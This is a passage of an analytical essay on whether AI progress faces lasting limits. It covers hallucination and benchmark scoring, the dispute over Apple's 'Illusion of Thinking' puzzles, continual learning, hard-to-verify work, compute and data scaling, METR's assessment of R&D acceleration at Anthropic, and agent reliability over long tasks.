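The theorem assumes that *δ* is small. This is reasonable straight after pretraining, because a model that predicts text well has to match how often things occur in it. A model that always answered "I don't know" would never state a falsehood. Its *δ* would be close to 1 if the training text rarely contained that answer, so the formula would allow an error rate of zero. Kalai and colleagues give a more useful example, a program that answers what it can with a database and a calculator and answers "I don't know" to everything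 else. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, the models that pretraining produces.

If a search puts the right birthday into the prompt, the model no longer has to recall a fact that may not have been in its training data. It can still misread the page, or guess when the search finds nothing.

Kalai and colleagues blame the way benchmarks are scored for the hallucinations that persist when developers train models further after pretraining. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so a guess with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points more on average than admitting uncertainty. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, including Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA, nine gave no credit for abstaining.

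One proposal is to tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated level *t*, and to deduct *t* / (1 − *t*) points for each mistake. At a level of 90%, the model loses 9 points for a mistake, so a guess with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 9 = −6 points on average. Guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90%. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) includes the incentive to guess in its account of fundamental limits, but this incentive comes from a scoring rule that people can change.

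### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Apple researchers reported an apparent limit that did not depend on missing knowledge. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle, each in a range of sizes. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involved swapping checkers and restacking blocks.

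The models solved small puzzles but scored almost zero beyond a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left in their budget. Giving them the solution method did not help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". But they tested only a handful of models and did not prove a theorem, so later systems might still do better.

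Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so the models had received zero for failing to solve impossible puzzles. Lawsen also calculated that listing the moves for the 13-disk Tower of Hanoi takes about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 allowed. When asked for a short program that prints the moves, several models solved the 15-disk version in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

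The length limit cannot explain the failures at eight disks, where the list takes only about 2,600 tokens. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues reported that the first wrong move with eight disks typically came around move 40 of 255, which counts against Lawsen's suggestion that the models chose to stop early. They removed the impossible crossings and the towers with more than 12 disks, and kept their conclusion. Models had already failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. The researchers had excluded tools to test the models' own reasoning.

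An independent replication, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025), supported part of each side's case. Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. On the Tower of Hanoi, it failed at around eight disks, even when the researchers asked for only a few moves at a time.

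Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offered another explanation for the remaining failures. They gave models an explicit rule for every Hanoi move, so the models did not need to plan. Accuracy still fell with length, roughly along a curve they had derived by assuming that small errors in attention build up. Their formula also fitted the multiplication results, but it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. With a prompt that marked the place of every digit, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash did better at multiplication than Pro did with a standard prompt. The new prompt would not have helped if the models had been unable to combine steps at all.

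*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that used a different harness to solve a much larger Tower of Hanoi puzzle, with 20 disks and 1,048,575 moves. The system gave each move to a separate agent, used votes to correct mistakes and threw out suspicious answers. The researchers divided the task into single moves themselves, so the result is better evidence of reliable execution than of planning.

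*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) still reports a sharp collapse in performance on a set of nine puzzles, for models including GPT-5 Pro. Some collapse is certain on the Tower of Hanoi if the test keeps adding disks, because a full list of moves for 40 disks has more than a trillion entries, too many for any current model to write out. Evidence of a limit in the models would have to come from where they fail and whether tools or a better harness move that point.

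### Testing whether a proof applies

We can judge whether a proof reveals a lasting limitation by checking whether it still applies to a model with tools, memory and more steps, and whether it concerns average cases or only the worst case. A worst-case proof shows that a system must fail on at least one input, which may be too unusual to ever come up in practice. An average-case proof shows that the system's average score over a whole range of inputs can't exceed some limit.

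He and colleagues define this difference precisely for models without a chain of thought. A task is "inherently serial" if no fixed-depth circuit can solve every input. It is "average-case serial" if, for long enough inputs, every such circuit fails on at least some fixed share of them. A model that writes no steps could still score almost 100% on a task that meets only the first definition. If the conjecture about TC⁰ is right, that model can do no better than guess on long inputs of the five-object task.

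| Result | Does it apply with more steps, tools or memory? | Which cases? |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on a single pass | No, written steps lift it | Worst case |
| Guessing on the five-object task without a chain | No, models solve it with a chain | Average |
| Errors on rare facts | Not if the model abstains or finds the fact | Average |
| Statements that a formal system cannot settle | Yes | At least one statement |

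The last row comes from *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026), which treats a language model as a formal system, a set of rules for deriving statements. It argues that any sufficiently expressive combination of a model and a program that checks its work has at least one statement it can neither prove nor refute. Tools do not remove this limit, but the theorem does not show that such statements are common or important. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that formal systems have such gaps, and have kept proving important theorems.

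Other impossibility results from 2026 describe trade-offs that designers can work around. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) proves that a model for long texts can have any two of three desirable properties but not all three. In its experiments, models whose memory grows with the text recalled more than models with fixed-size memory. With an external memory tool, fixed-size models in *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) solved logic problems with 1,000 connected parts, larger than any they had trained on, though their gains on the Tower of Hanoi were smaller.

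*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives a very steep fall in accuracy beyond a certain point. It uses this result to explain why systems with tools beat reasoning models such as o3 on a programming benchmark at about a third of the cost. The thesis presents its impossibility results as rules for designing better systems.

Some limits apply to every AI system, with or without tools. Kalai and colleagues point out that even a superhuman AI on an ordinary computer could not break the laws of computational complexity. For example, if an encryption method is sound, neither such a system nor a person can read a message without the key in any practical amount of time. A benchmark made of such messages would have a lot of scale headroom but no reachable headroom, and a score of zero on it would not be evidence of a limit on other kinds of work.

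## Obstacles in learning, checking and resources

Most of the weaknesses that sceptics now cite have not been proved impossible to fix. Some could still last for years, because nobody knows how to fix them or because the fix costs too much. Those most likely to last involve how models learn, how hard some work is to check, and how much data, hardware, electricity and money developers can get.

### Learning on the job

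A language model normally doesn't get better at a job over several months the way a new employee does, because its internal numbers stay fixed after training. Whatever a user teaches it in one session is gone in the next unless the harness has saved it. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, based much of his case for slower progress on models' inability to learn on the job in his essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). He compared the usual workaround to teaching the saxophone by giving a student one attempt, writing down what went wrong, and handing the notes to a new student. Patel had given models routine work on his podcast, such as rewriting transcripts, and found that he could not train them as he would train an employee. He did not consider the obstacle permanent, and gave AI a 50% chance of learning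 on the job as well as a person by 2032.

Ordinary benchmarks cannot detect a model's failure to learn from experience. Suppose a model and a new employee both fail 40% of their tasks in the first week, and the employee's failure rate halves every month. After three months the employee fails 5% and the model still fails 40%, but they would get the same score on a benchmark given in the first week.

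The obvious remedy is to keep training the model on its own work, but training a network on new material tends to damage what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Everyday work also provides few clear signals about which actions were right. A company that serves one model to millions of customers would have to store and run a separate version for each of them.

Developers have mostly worked around the problem by letting the system keep records. On ARC-AGI-3, a harness that kept the model's reasoning from move to move made a perfect score possible. But those games take people minutes, and a job lasts much longer. If an employee's messages and documents come to 20,000 tokens a day, a million tokens hold only 50 working days, after which the system has to summarise or search the older material. Developers can also train the next model on the current one's mistakes, so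 the product improves even if no single copy does. That doesn't help with a firm's private habits, which the developer never sees.

A good test would give people and AI systems the same unfamiliar job for several weeks and compare how fast their errors fall. If the systems improved as fast as the people, it wouldn't matter whether they did it by taking notes or by changing the model. There is little evidence of this kind. In May 2026, Epoch AI described the results on learning over many games as negative but patchy.

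### Learning from few examples

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in a November 2025 interview with Patel that models generalise much worse than people do. He compared them to a student who becomes one of the best competitive programmers after 10,000 hours of practice, but who will probably have a worse career than a student who does well after only 100 hours. He thought that, after years of progress through scale, further progress was coming to depend on new ideas. He expected a system that learns like a person within 5 to 20 years.

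AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the computer game StarCraft II, is a clear case of inefficient learning. It began by imitating 971,000 games between people, which at ten minutes each would take a person more than 18 years to play without stopping. It then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years, while the best human players need only a tiny fraction of that practice.

The inefficiency matters less where examples are easy to produce. A computer can run thousands of games at once, and every copy of the finished system has the skill. But nobody can generate 971,000 corporate mergers or clinical trials for a model to practise on, so inefficient learning could hold AI back in those kinds of work.

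Some of the evidence for this obstacle has disappeared. The April 2025 prediction that AGI would not be near at the start of 2030 rested partly on low ARC-AGI-2 scores. Models have since solved most of its puzzles, and the best ones usually finish ARC-AGI-3's levels in fewer moves than the median human tester. The claim that models cannot work out an unfamiliar rule from a few tries is no longer plausible. The narrower claim that *building* such a model takes far more examples than a person ever sees remains plausible. Practice on millions of similar puzzles may account for part of the ARC gains, which would fit this claim.

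The best models can now finish some software tasks that take a person a working week. Such tasks require hierarchical planning, which means breaking a large task into smaller ones and those into smaller ones again. This is evidence, at least in software, against sceptics who also cite hierarchical planning as an obstacle.

Researchers could measure how much of the problem remains by picking a field absent from a model's training data and counting the examples the model needs to reach a set standard. If that count fell from one generation of models to the next, the obstacle would be shrinking. If models improved only in fields where developers had added a lot of practice material, Sutskever's diagnosis would look right.

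### Work that is hard to check

Reinforcement learning needs some way to score each attempt. In 2025, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed a "verifier's law", that the easier it is to check a task's results, the easier it is to train AI to do the task. Sudoku is hard to solve but takes seconds to check, whereas checking an essay full of factual claims can take longer than writing it. According to Wei, training works best when people agree on what a good answer is, and when checks are quick and accurate, can be run many at a time, and can rank answers from better to worse.

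A grader's accuracy matters a lot when most attempts fail. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a hard problem and five are correct. A grader that judges 99% of answers correctly would accept about five right answers and one wrong one, so 84% of the rewards would go to correct answers. A grader that is right 90% of the time would accept about 4.5 right answers and 9.5 wrong ones. About two thirds of the rewards would then go to wrong answers, and training would strengthen whatever produced them.

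If Wei is right, hard-to-check work should lag behind mathematics and programming, as it did in METR's results of November 2026. But models had also become better at designing AI evaluations over the previous year, which suggests that they can still improve at such work.

A lag can also have a simpler cause than the difficulty of checking, as the mathematics benchmark SOOHAK shows. *Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes 439 problems that mathematicians wrote from scratch, most of them at graduate or research level. The Challenge part has 340 sound problems, and the Refusal part has 99 flawed ones that contain a contradiction, lack a necessary assumption or have no unique answer. A model gets credit on a flawed problem only if it identifies the flaw.

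| Model | Sound problems solved | Flaws found | Flaws found at least once in three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30.4% | 41.4% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 43.1% | 61.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11.3% | 43.8% | 60.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.4% | 26.6% | 33.3% |
| GLM-5 | 9.6% | 49.5% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.0% | 2.7% | 5.1% |

More computation helped models solve the sound problems. In the Qwen3 family, the share of problems solved at least once in three attempts rose from 2.9% for the smallest model to 15.3% for one about 50 times as large. GPT-OSS-120B improved from 18.5% to 29.7% with a higher reasoning setting and five times as many tokens. Son and colleagues found no similar improvement in spotting flaws and left the cause to later research.

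Training may explain the differences in the table. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B solve about the same share of the sound problems, but one finds flaws 16 times as often as the other, which general ability cannot explain. Training a model only on problems with a known answer rewards it for always giving one, much as benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know" reward guessing. GLM-5 found three quarters of the flaws at least once in three attempts but only half on an average attempt, so it often misses flaws it is able to find.

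A mathematician can confirm that a problem is flawed, and a developer could make training problems by deleting assumptions from sound ones. By Wei's criteria, this weakness should therefore be fairly easy to fix with training. It looks more like a skill developers had neglected than a bottleneck.

The scores have other limits as evidence. Most problems entered the Challenge part only after GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-235B and another large open model failed to solve them, which lowers those models' scores. Son and colleagues gave 25 human participants a sample containing only sound problems, so nobody has measured how well people find the flaws. Every problem also asks for a short final answer, and the team accepts that this leaves out mathematics that a proof or a counterexample would test better, according to The Decoder's *New math benchmark*. The models in the table date from 2025 and early 2026,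 before the systems that solved famous open problems. The team plans to release the problems at the end of 2026, which would let anyone test whether newer models still miss the flaws.

To settle whether difficulty in checking holds back progress on hard-to-check work in general, researchers could give several generations of models two tests on the same subject, one marked by a program and one by a fixed panel of experts. If the models improved only on the program-marked test, checking would be a bottleneck. If they improved on both together, skills learned on checkable work would be carrying over.

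### What more computation buys

Developers can often improve a model by training it with more computation, but each further improvement costs more than the last. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind measured this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). When the developer chooses the model's size and the amount of text well, their results imply roughly

prediction error = *E* + *k* × *C*^(−0.15)

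where *C* is the training computation and *k* is a constant. *E* is the error that no model can avoid, because even a perfect model cannot know exactly what a writer will put next. The table shows how the avoidable part shrinks, for a first training run that costs $100 million, if costs rise in proportion to computation.

| Computation | Cost | Avoidable error left | Removed by this step |
|---|---|---|---|
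| 1 | $100 million | 100% | |
| 10 | $1 billion | 71% | 29 points |
| 100 | $10 billion | 50% | 21 points |
| 1,000 | $100 billion | 35% | 15 points |

The last step costs 100 times as much as the first and removes half as much error. This is the main argument that progress will slow when budgets stop growing.

However, the formula does not directly predict what a model can do. A small fall in prediction error can bring a useful new ability, and a model can gain abilities with hardly any fall. OpenAI's models barely improved by this measure between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while their benchmark results improved greatly. Prices also fall, and better methods reach the same error with less computation, so a method that halves the computation needed has the same effect as doubling the number of chips.

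### Data, chips, power and money

According to the same results, a developer who uses 100 times as much computation should train on about ten times as much text. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the public stock of usable human text was about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Starting from a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, developers could therefore increase data 20-fold and computation about 400-fold, or between two and three of the table's steps, before running out of text.

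Developers can partly make up for a shortage of human text by training on the same text several times or by adding images and video. Reinforcement learning also turns the model's own successful attempts into new training examples. But this works best where a program can check the attempts, so the shortage would hurt most in subjects where answers are hard to check.

Chips and electricity limit the size of a single training run. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated that developers could probably train a model with about 10,000 times the computation of GPT-4 by the end of the decade. It expected power and chip production to be the tightest limits, ahead of data. That would allow computation to grow about 3.7 times a year from GPT-4's release in 2023. By the formula above, such a run would leave about a quarter of GPT-4's avoidable error. These limits therefore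 seem to cap the rate of growth up to 2030 rather than stop it, although an estimate from 2024 cannot account for what utilities and chip makers have built since.

One temporary source of growth, the rising share of computation that goes to reinforcement learning, may run out sooner. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* based its prediction of a slowdown on this. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of a company's training computation and grows tenfold a year while the total grows fourfold, its share passes 15% after three years and nears 100% after five. After that, the computation used for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total.

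Money has not been a constraint so far. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 he covers. If companies spent a constant share of revenue on training, 8-fold growth would pay for almost one step of the table every year.

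The figures can rise even if each company grows at a constant rate. Todd puts OpenAI's annual growth at three- to fourfold and Anthropic's at about tenfold. If one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third.

Revenue cannot grow eightfold a year for long. Starting from $30 billion, it would reach about $120 trillion after four years, roughly the size of the world economy. Money for ever larger training runs will therefore become scarce at some point unless costs fall, but these figures do not show how capable AI systems will be by then. It would be useful to track the annual growth in the computation used for the largest training runs, and the pace of capability gains after that growth slows. If capabilities kept improving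 at the old pace on a flat budget, computation would not have been the bottleneck.

### METR's investigation inside Anthropic

The most ambitious reply to all these arguments is that AI will help remove its own bottlenecks. AI systems already write code, run experiments and suggest ideas at the companies that build them. They might find a method for continual learning, build better graders, or use the same chips more efficiently.

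METR's staff looked for this effect while working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to benchmark scores of unreleased models, data on training computation and staff surveys. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR had thought a large acceleration would be surprising, because diminishing returns and the dependence on computation should have made it hard to achieve.

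The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its growth since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Epoch AI found that progress had already sped up with the first reasoning models, so the comparison period was not a slow one for the industry.

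METR saw no sign that bottlenecks in algorithms, training computation, computation for experiments or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident of this, because new information had changed its view several times during the investigation. Outsiders can't check the finding, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026) lists the details of bottlenecks and the estimates of algorithmic progress among the redacted items. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other AI developers.

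The public figure of 1.9 also depends on how the data are analysed and which models are included. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. One explanation for the 1.4 is that Anthropic's earlier progress was better than its scores suggest. If the earlier rate was understated by a quarter, an acceleration of 1.9 falls to about 1.4. Another explanation is that rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks. According to thezvi, adding unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and someone who looks only at public models can still argue that the rate has hardly changed apart from one jump.

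The link to hard-to-check work is even weaker, because AECI consists mainly of tasks with verifiable answers. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define. But METR also notes that growth in AECI has sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects.

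The investigation is good evidence that no bottleneck had slowed Anthropic's progress on checkable tasks by October 2026. It is much weaker evidence about the years after 2027 and about learning on the job, which the benchmarks barely test.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the present acceleration, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the reason. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and is only beginning to make fully autonomous contributions. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of a catastrophe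 from them was low.

AI would have to speed up the researchers by much more than a factor of two to double the overall pace. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the investigation, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that capability depends on training computation multiplied by software efficiency. If software normally supplies half the growth and computation does not speed up, software progress has to triple for the total to double. If software supplies two thirds, its progress has to be 2.5 times as fast.

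Researchers also need computation to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental computation matter equally, so software progress is proportional to the square root of each. Making software progress two to three times as fast with the same computation then requires four to nine times as much labour. The labour needed keeps growing, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra's rough estimate for today is a tenfold speed-up of the researchers, close to the figure of about twelve that Anthropic's staff report informally.

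Rising inputs can hide diminishing returns for a long time. Computer chips are the standard example. Bloom and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Density kept doubling at a steady rate because companies kept adding researchers. AI progress could likewise hold steady while the supply of AI labour grows rapidly, then slow down as soon as that growth stops.

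Hardware may explain some of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation, but companies also use chips to run experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers have become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more computation. He uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computation^0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, computation accounts for 45% of the gain, measured in doublings. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below half. He infers the growth in experimental computation from the incentive, so Anthropic's actual figures could confirm or refute his argument.

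### Whether computation will hold AI researchers back

Research speed depends heavily on how far extra labour can make up for a fixed supply of computation. The table compares three possibilities, each giving equal weight to labour and computation. Research speed and labour both start at 1, and computation stays constant.

| Labour | Speed if labour cannot replace computation | Speed if it can do so with difficulty | Speed if it can do so fairly easily |
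|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 |

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that doubling the pace of research through extra labour rules out the strongest bottleneck views, which correspond to the column of ones. It does not rule out a slightly higher ceiling. In the difficult replacement case, research quickly becomes 80% faster and then hardly speeds up again, however much labour AI adds. That ceiling is uncertain, since it is higher if computation matters less than labour.

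Davidson assumes that labour sped up while the supply of computation did not. If Tadepalli is right about the chips for experiments, METR's result is weaker evidence of what labour can do alone, and even the strong view could still hold in a modified form. Davidson also mentions that the value of some algorithms may only be apparent at a larger scale, in which case researchers could not find them by running more small experiments.

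Choosing experiments better would ease a shortage of computation. If AI systems could reach the same findings with half the computation, that would help as much as doubling the number of chips. The gain might not carry over to the largest and most expensive experiments, where a company can afford only a few tries.

Hard-to-check work could also limit the speed-up. If AI did 90% of a research project 100 times as fast and people did the other 10% at their old speed, the project would be only about nine times as fast. Speeding up the 90% further would then make almost no difference. The remaining 10% may well include the judgement that METR found borderline in its tests, such as deciding what is worth measuring.

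Forecasters disagree most about whether the gains will compound. A better model speeds up research, which produces an even better model, but each round makes the next idea harder to find. If one round raises the pace by 50% and growing difficulty cuts it by 20%, the pace rises by 20% overall (1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2). If difficulty cuts it by 40% instead, the pace falls by 10% (1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9). Cotra calculates that simple compounding would lead to superintelligence within a year, but calls this the naive extrapolation. Davidson expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he used to, but thinks the evidence on compounding is still inconclusive. Even without compounding, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

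A few years of data should settle much of this. If the pace at Anthropic keeps rising while its spending on experiments grows at the old rate, computation is a weak bottleneck. If the pace levels off near twice the old rate while AI labour keeps multiplying, that would suggest a ceiling like the one in the table. Outsiders could distinguish these cases only if companies published how much computation their experiments use, and Anthropic has so far not published the most useful of those figures.

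## Reliability and real work after a benchmark is solved

A model that scores 97% on a benchmark can gain at most three more points. But someone who asks it a hundred such questions a day still gets about three wrong answers, and a job that depends on all hundred answers will usually contain a mistake. Researchers have begun to measure how reliable models are on tasks they can already do, and AI companies have started to publish how often their agents complete real work.

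### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam*, which Kelly and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in November 2026, has 544 prompts that most people can answer. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front are not steaming. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts come in 136 families, each with four closely related versions of one task.

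The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly in a single attempt. When every repeat and every version had to be right, they passed only 85.8% of the families on average, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. One weaker model dropped to 18.6%. The top five can still gain 2 to 4 points on the single-attempt score and about 8 to 20 on the stricter one. They could solve every family within four tries, so they mostly lacked consistency rather than ability.

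The failures also cluster in certain families. If a family requires four correct runs of each of its four prompts, a model has to give 16 correct answers. A model that was right 97% of the time, with independent answers, would do this for only 61% of families (0.97¹⁶). The best models did much better than that, so they must have answered most families correctly every time and made their mistakes on a few. Developers can find and study those families, but they could do little about random errors.

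Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Longer reasoning helped the models much less with pictures than with text and symbols, probably because it cannot correct a detail that the model misread at the start.

These figures make the models look less reliable on easy questions than they are in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a prompt that had caused at least one error when five models tried it four times each. This filter removed most of the prompts that models never fail, but it let in many that they rarely fail. A prompt that every model answers correctly 95% of the time still has a 64% chance of causing at least one error in 20 attempts.

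### How small errors add up

According to an argument associated with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, language models are bound to fail at long tasks. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the result, it completes *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. Even a small chance of error per step makes success very unlikely in a long enough task.

| Success per step | Success on a 100-step task | Number of steps completed half the time |
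|---|---|---|
| 98% | 13% | 34 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

The same formula also gives reason for optimism, because halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task that a model can complete. Raising single-step accuracy from 98% to 99.9% adds less than two points to a test of single steps, which would look like saturation, but it makes the achievable task 20 times as long. A nearly solved test of short questions can therefore hide large gains in longer work.

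One objection to the argument is that a mistake need not ruin the task, because a model can notice and correct it. Suppose a model is right 98% of the time on each step and catches and repairs 90% of its errors. Its effective error rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 13% to 82%. Coding agents correct errors this way when they run their code and fix what breaks. The system that completed a million moves of the Tower of Hanoi used votes among several agents to correct errors.

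The formula also assumes that errors are independent. If a model completes 90 out of 100 tasks perfectly and always fails the other ten at the same kind of step, the formula might predict from its average success per step that it would fail nearly every long task, even though it completes most of them.

### Half-lives and repeated runs

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, tested a version of the compounding argument on METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of work, measured in the time a person would need. Its success rate would then decay exponentially with task length, and doubling the length would square the chance of success. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should therefore complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks.

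In this model, an agent's time horizon at a success rate *q* is ln(*q*) / ln(0.5) times its horizon at 50%. The horizon should be about a third as long at 80% success, a seventh at 90%, a seventieth at 99% and a seven-hundredth at 99.9%. METR had measured horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted third, given the noise in the data.

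If horizons double every seven months, as METR first estimated, the 99% horizon reaches a given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. At the late-2026 pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, the gap would be less than two years.

People did not fit the model. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so the model predicts a success rate of about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20% of those. They may have been better than AI agents at recovering from mistakes. But Ord pointed out that pooling people of different ability would produce the same pattern even if each person had a constant failure rate.

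In February 2026, Ord concluded from later analyses that agents probably do not have a constant failure rate after all, and that the rate declines as a task goes on. If so, an agent that completed the first hour of a long task without failing would be less likely to fail in the second.

Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that success rates at different task lengths cannot establish such a decline. Suppose that at every task length, an agent has a half-life of one hour on the hard half of tasks and eight hours on the easy half.

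| Task length | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 92% | 71% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 84% | 55% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 71% | 38% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 50% | 25% |

On average, the agent completes 55% of two-hour tasks and 38% of four-hour tasks. If it had the same constant failure rate on all tasks, it would complete only about 30% of the four-hour ones (55% squared). The agent therefore seems to become more reliable as it works, even though its failure rate is constant on each kind of task.

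Repeating a task can show whether an agent's failure rate changes as it works. If the rate is constant, the agent is as likely to complete a one-hour task twice in a row as to complete a two-hour task once. In the example, it does each 55% of the time, with the one-hour task chosen at random. If the failure rate fell during a task, two one-hour runs would go wrong more often than one two-hour run, and if it rose, they would go wrong less often.

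METR had run each model several times on the same tasks, so Zhao could apply this test. No model showed clear evidence of a falling failure rate. For the five most capable models in METR's older data, the failure rate appeared to rise during a task. Nine of the ten most capable models in the newer data showed the same pattern, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people doing.

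A rising rate would fit LeCun's view that errors build up, but Zhao suggests that difficulty for an AI agent may instead grow faster than the time a person needs. Researchers would have to test agents on longer and shorter versions of the same task to tell these explanations apart. Zhao's test also assumes that separate runs fail independently and that the mix of hard and easy tasks is the same among long tasks as among short ones.

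METR's repeated runs clearly show that models tend to pass or fail the same task every time. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. A model with a 50% success rate is therefore closer to reliably doing half of the tasks than to having an even chance on each one. Trying again helps less than the compounding formula predicts, but a user who learns which tasks a model can do may find it much more dependable than its average score suggests.

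### Success at 50% and at 95%

In May 2026, Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, objected to METR's 16-hour estimate for Claude Mythos Preview on grounds of reliability, which he considers the main problem with generative AI. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% would leave "plenty of headroom" on the same tasks, and requiring 95% would leave more.

The same model's horizon at 80% success was four hours. How much that matters depends on how much work it takes to find a failure. Suppose an agent attempts a 16-hour job, and an engineer takes half an hour to check the result and does the whole job by hand if the agent has failed. At 50% success, the engineer spends an average of 8.5 hours on the job instead of 16. If nobody checks the result, customers receive failed work half the time.

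The main reply to Marcus comes from METR's original results. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50% but doubled at nearly the same pace, every 204 days compared with 207. If both keep rising together, models will reach 80% success on tasks of any given length two or three doublings after they reach 50%, which is a year or so at the old pace and less at the present one.

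This reply does not extend to 95%, because METR had too few tasks to measure horizons at such high success rates. A model that succeeds 95% of the time has a 36% chance of passing all 20 tasks in a sample, so it would be hard to distinguish from a perfect one. A test in which 5% of the tasks are impossible also cannot measure success at 99%. Marcus acknowledged that there were no data at 95% or 99%. Models plausibly have a lot of room to improve at these success rates, but no one knows how much or how quickly they are improving.

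Marcus also warned against extending the trend, comparing it to expecting a baby that doubles its weight in four months to keep doubling until college. But the length of tasks that models can complete kept growing from May to November. Marcus also objected that METR's graph covers only software and so gives little evidence about most jobs. That objection is harder to answer with METR's data.

### Agents at work inside AI companies

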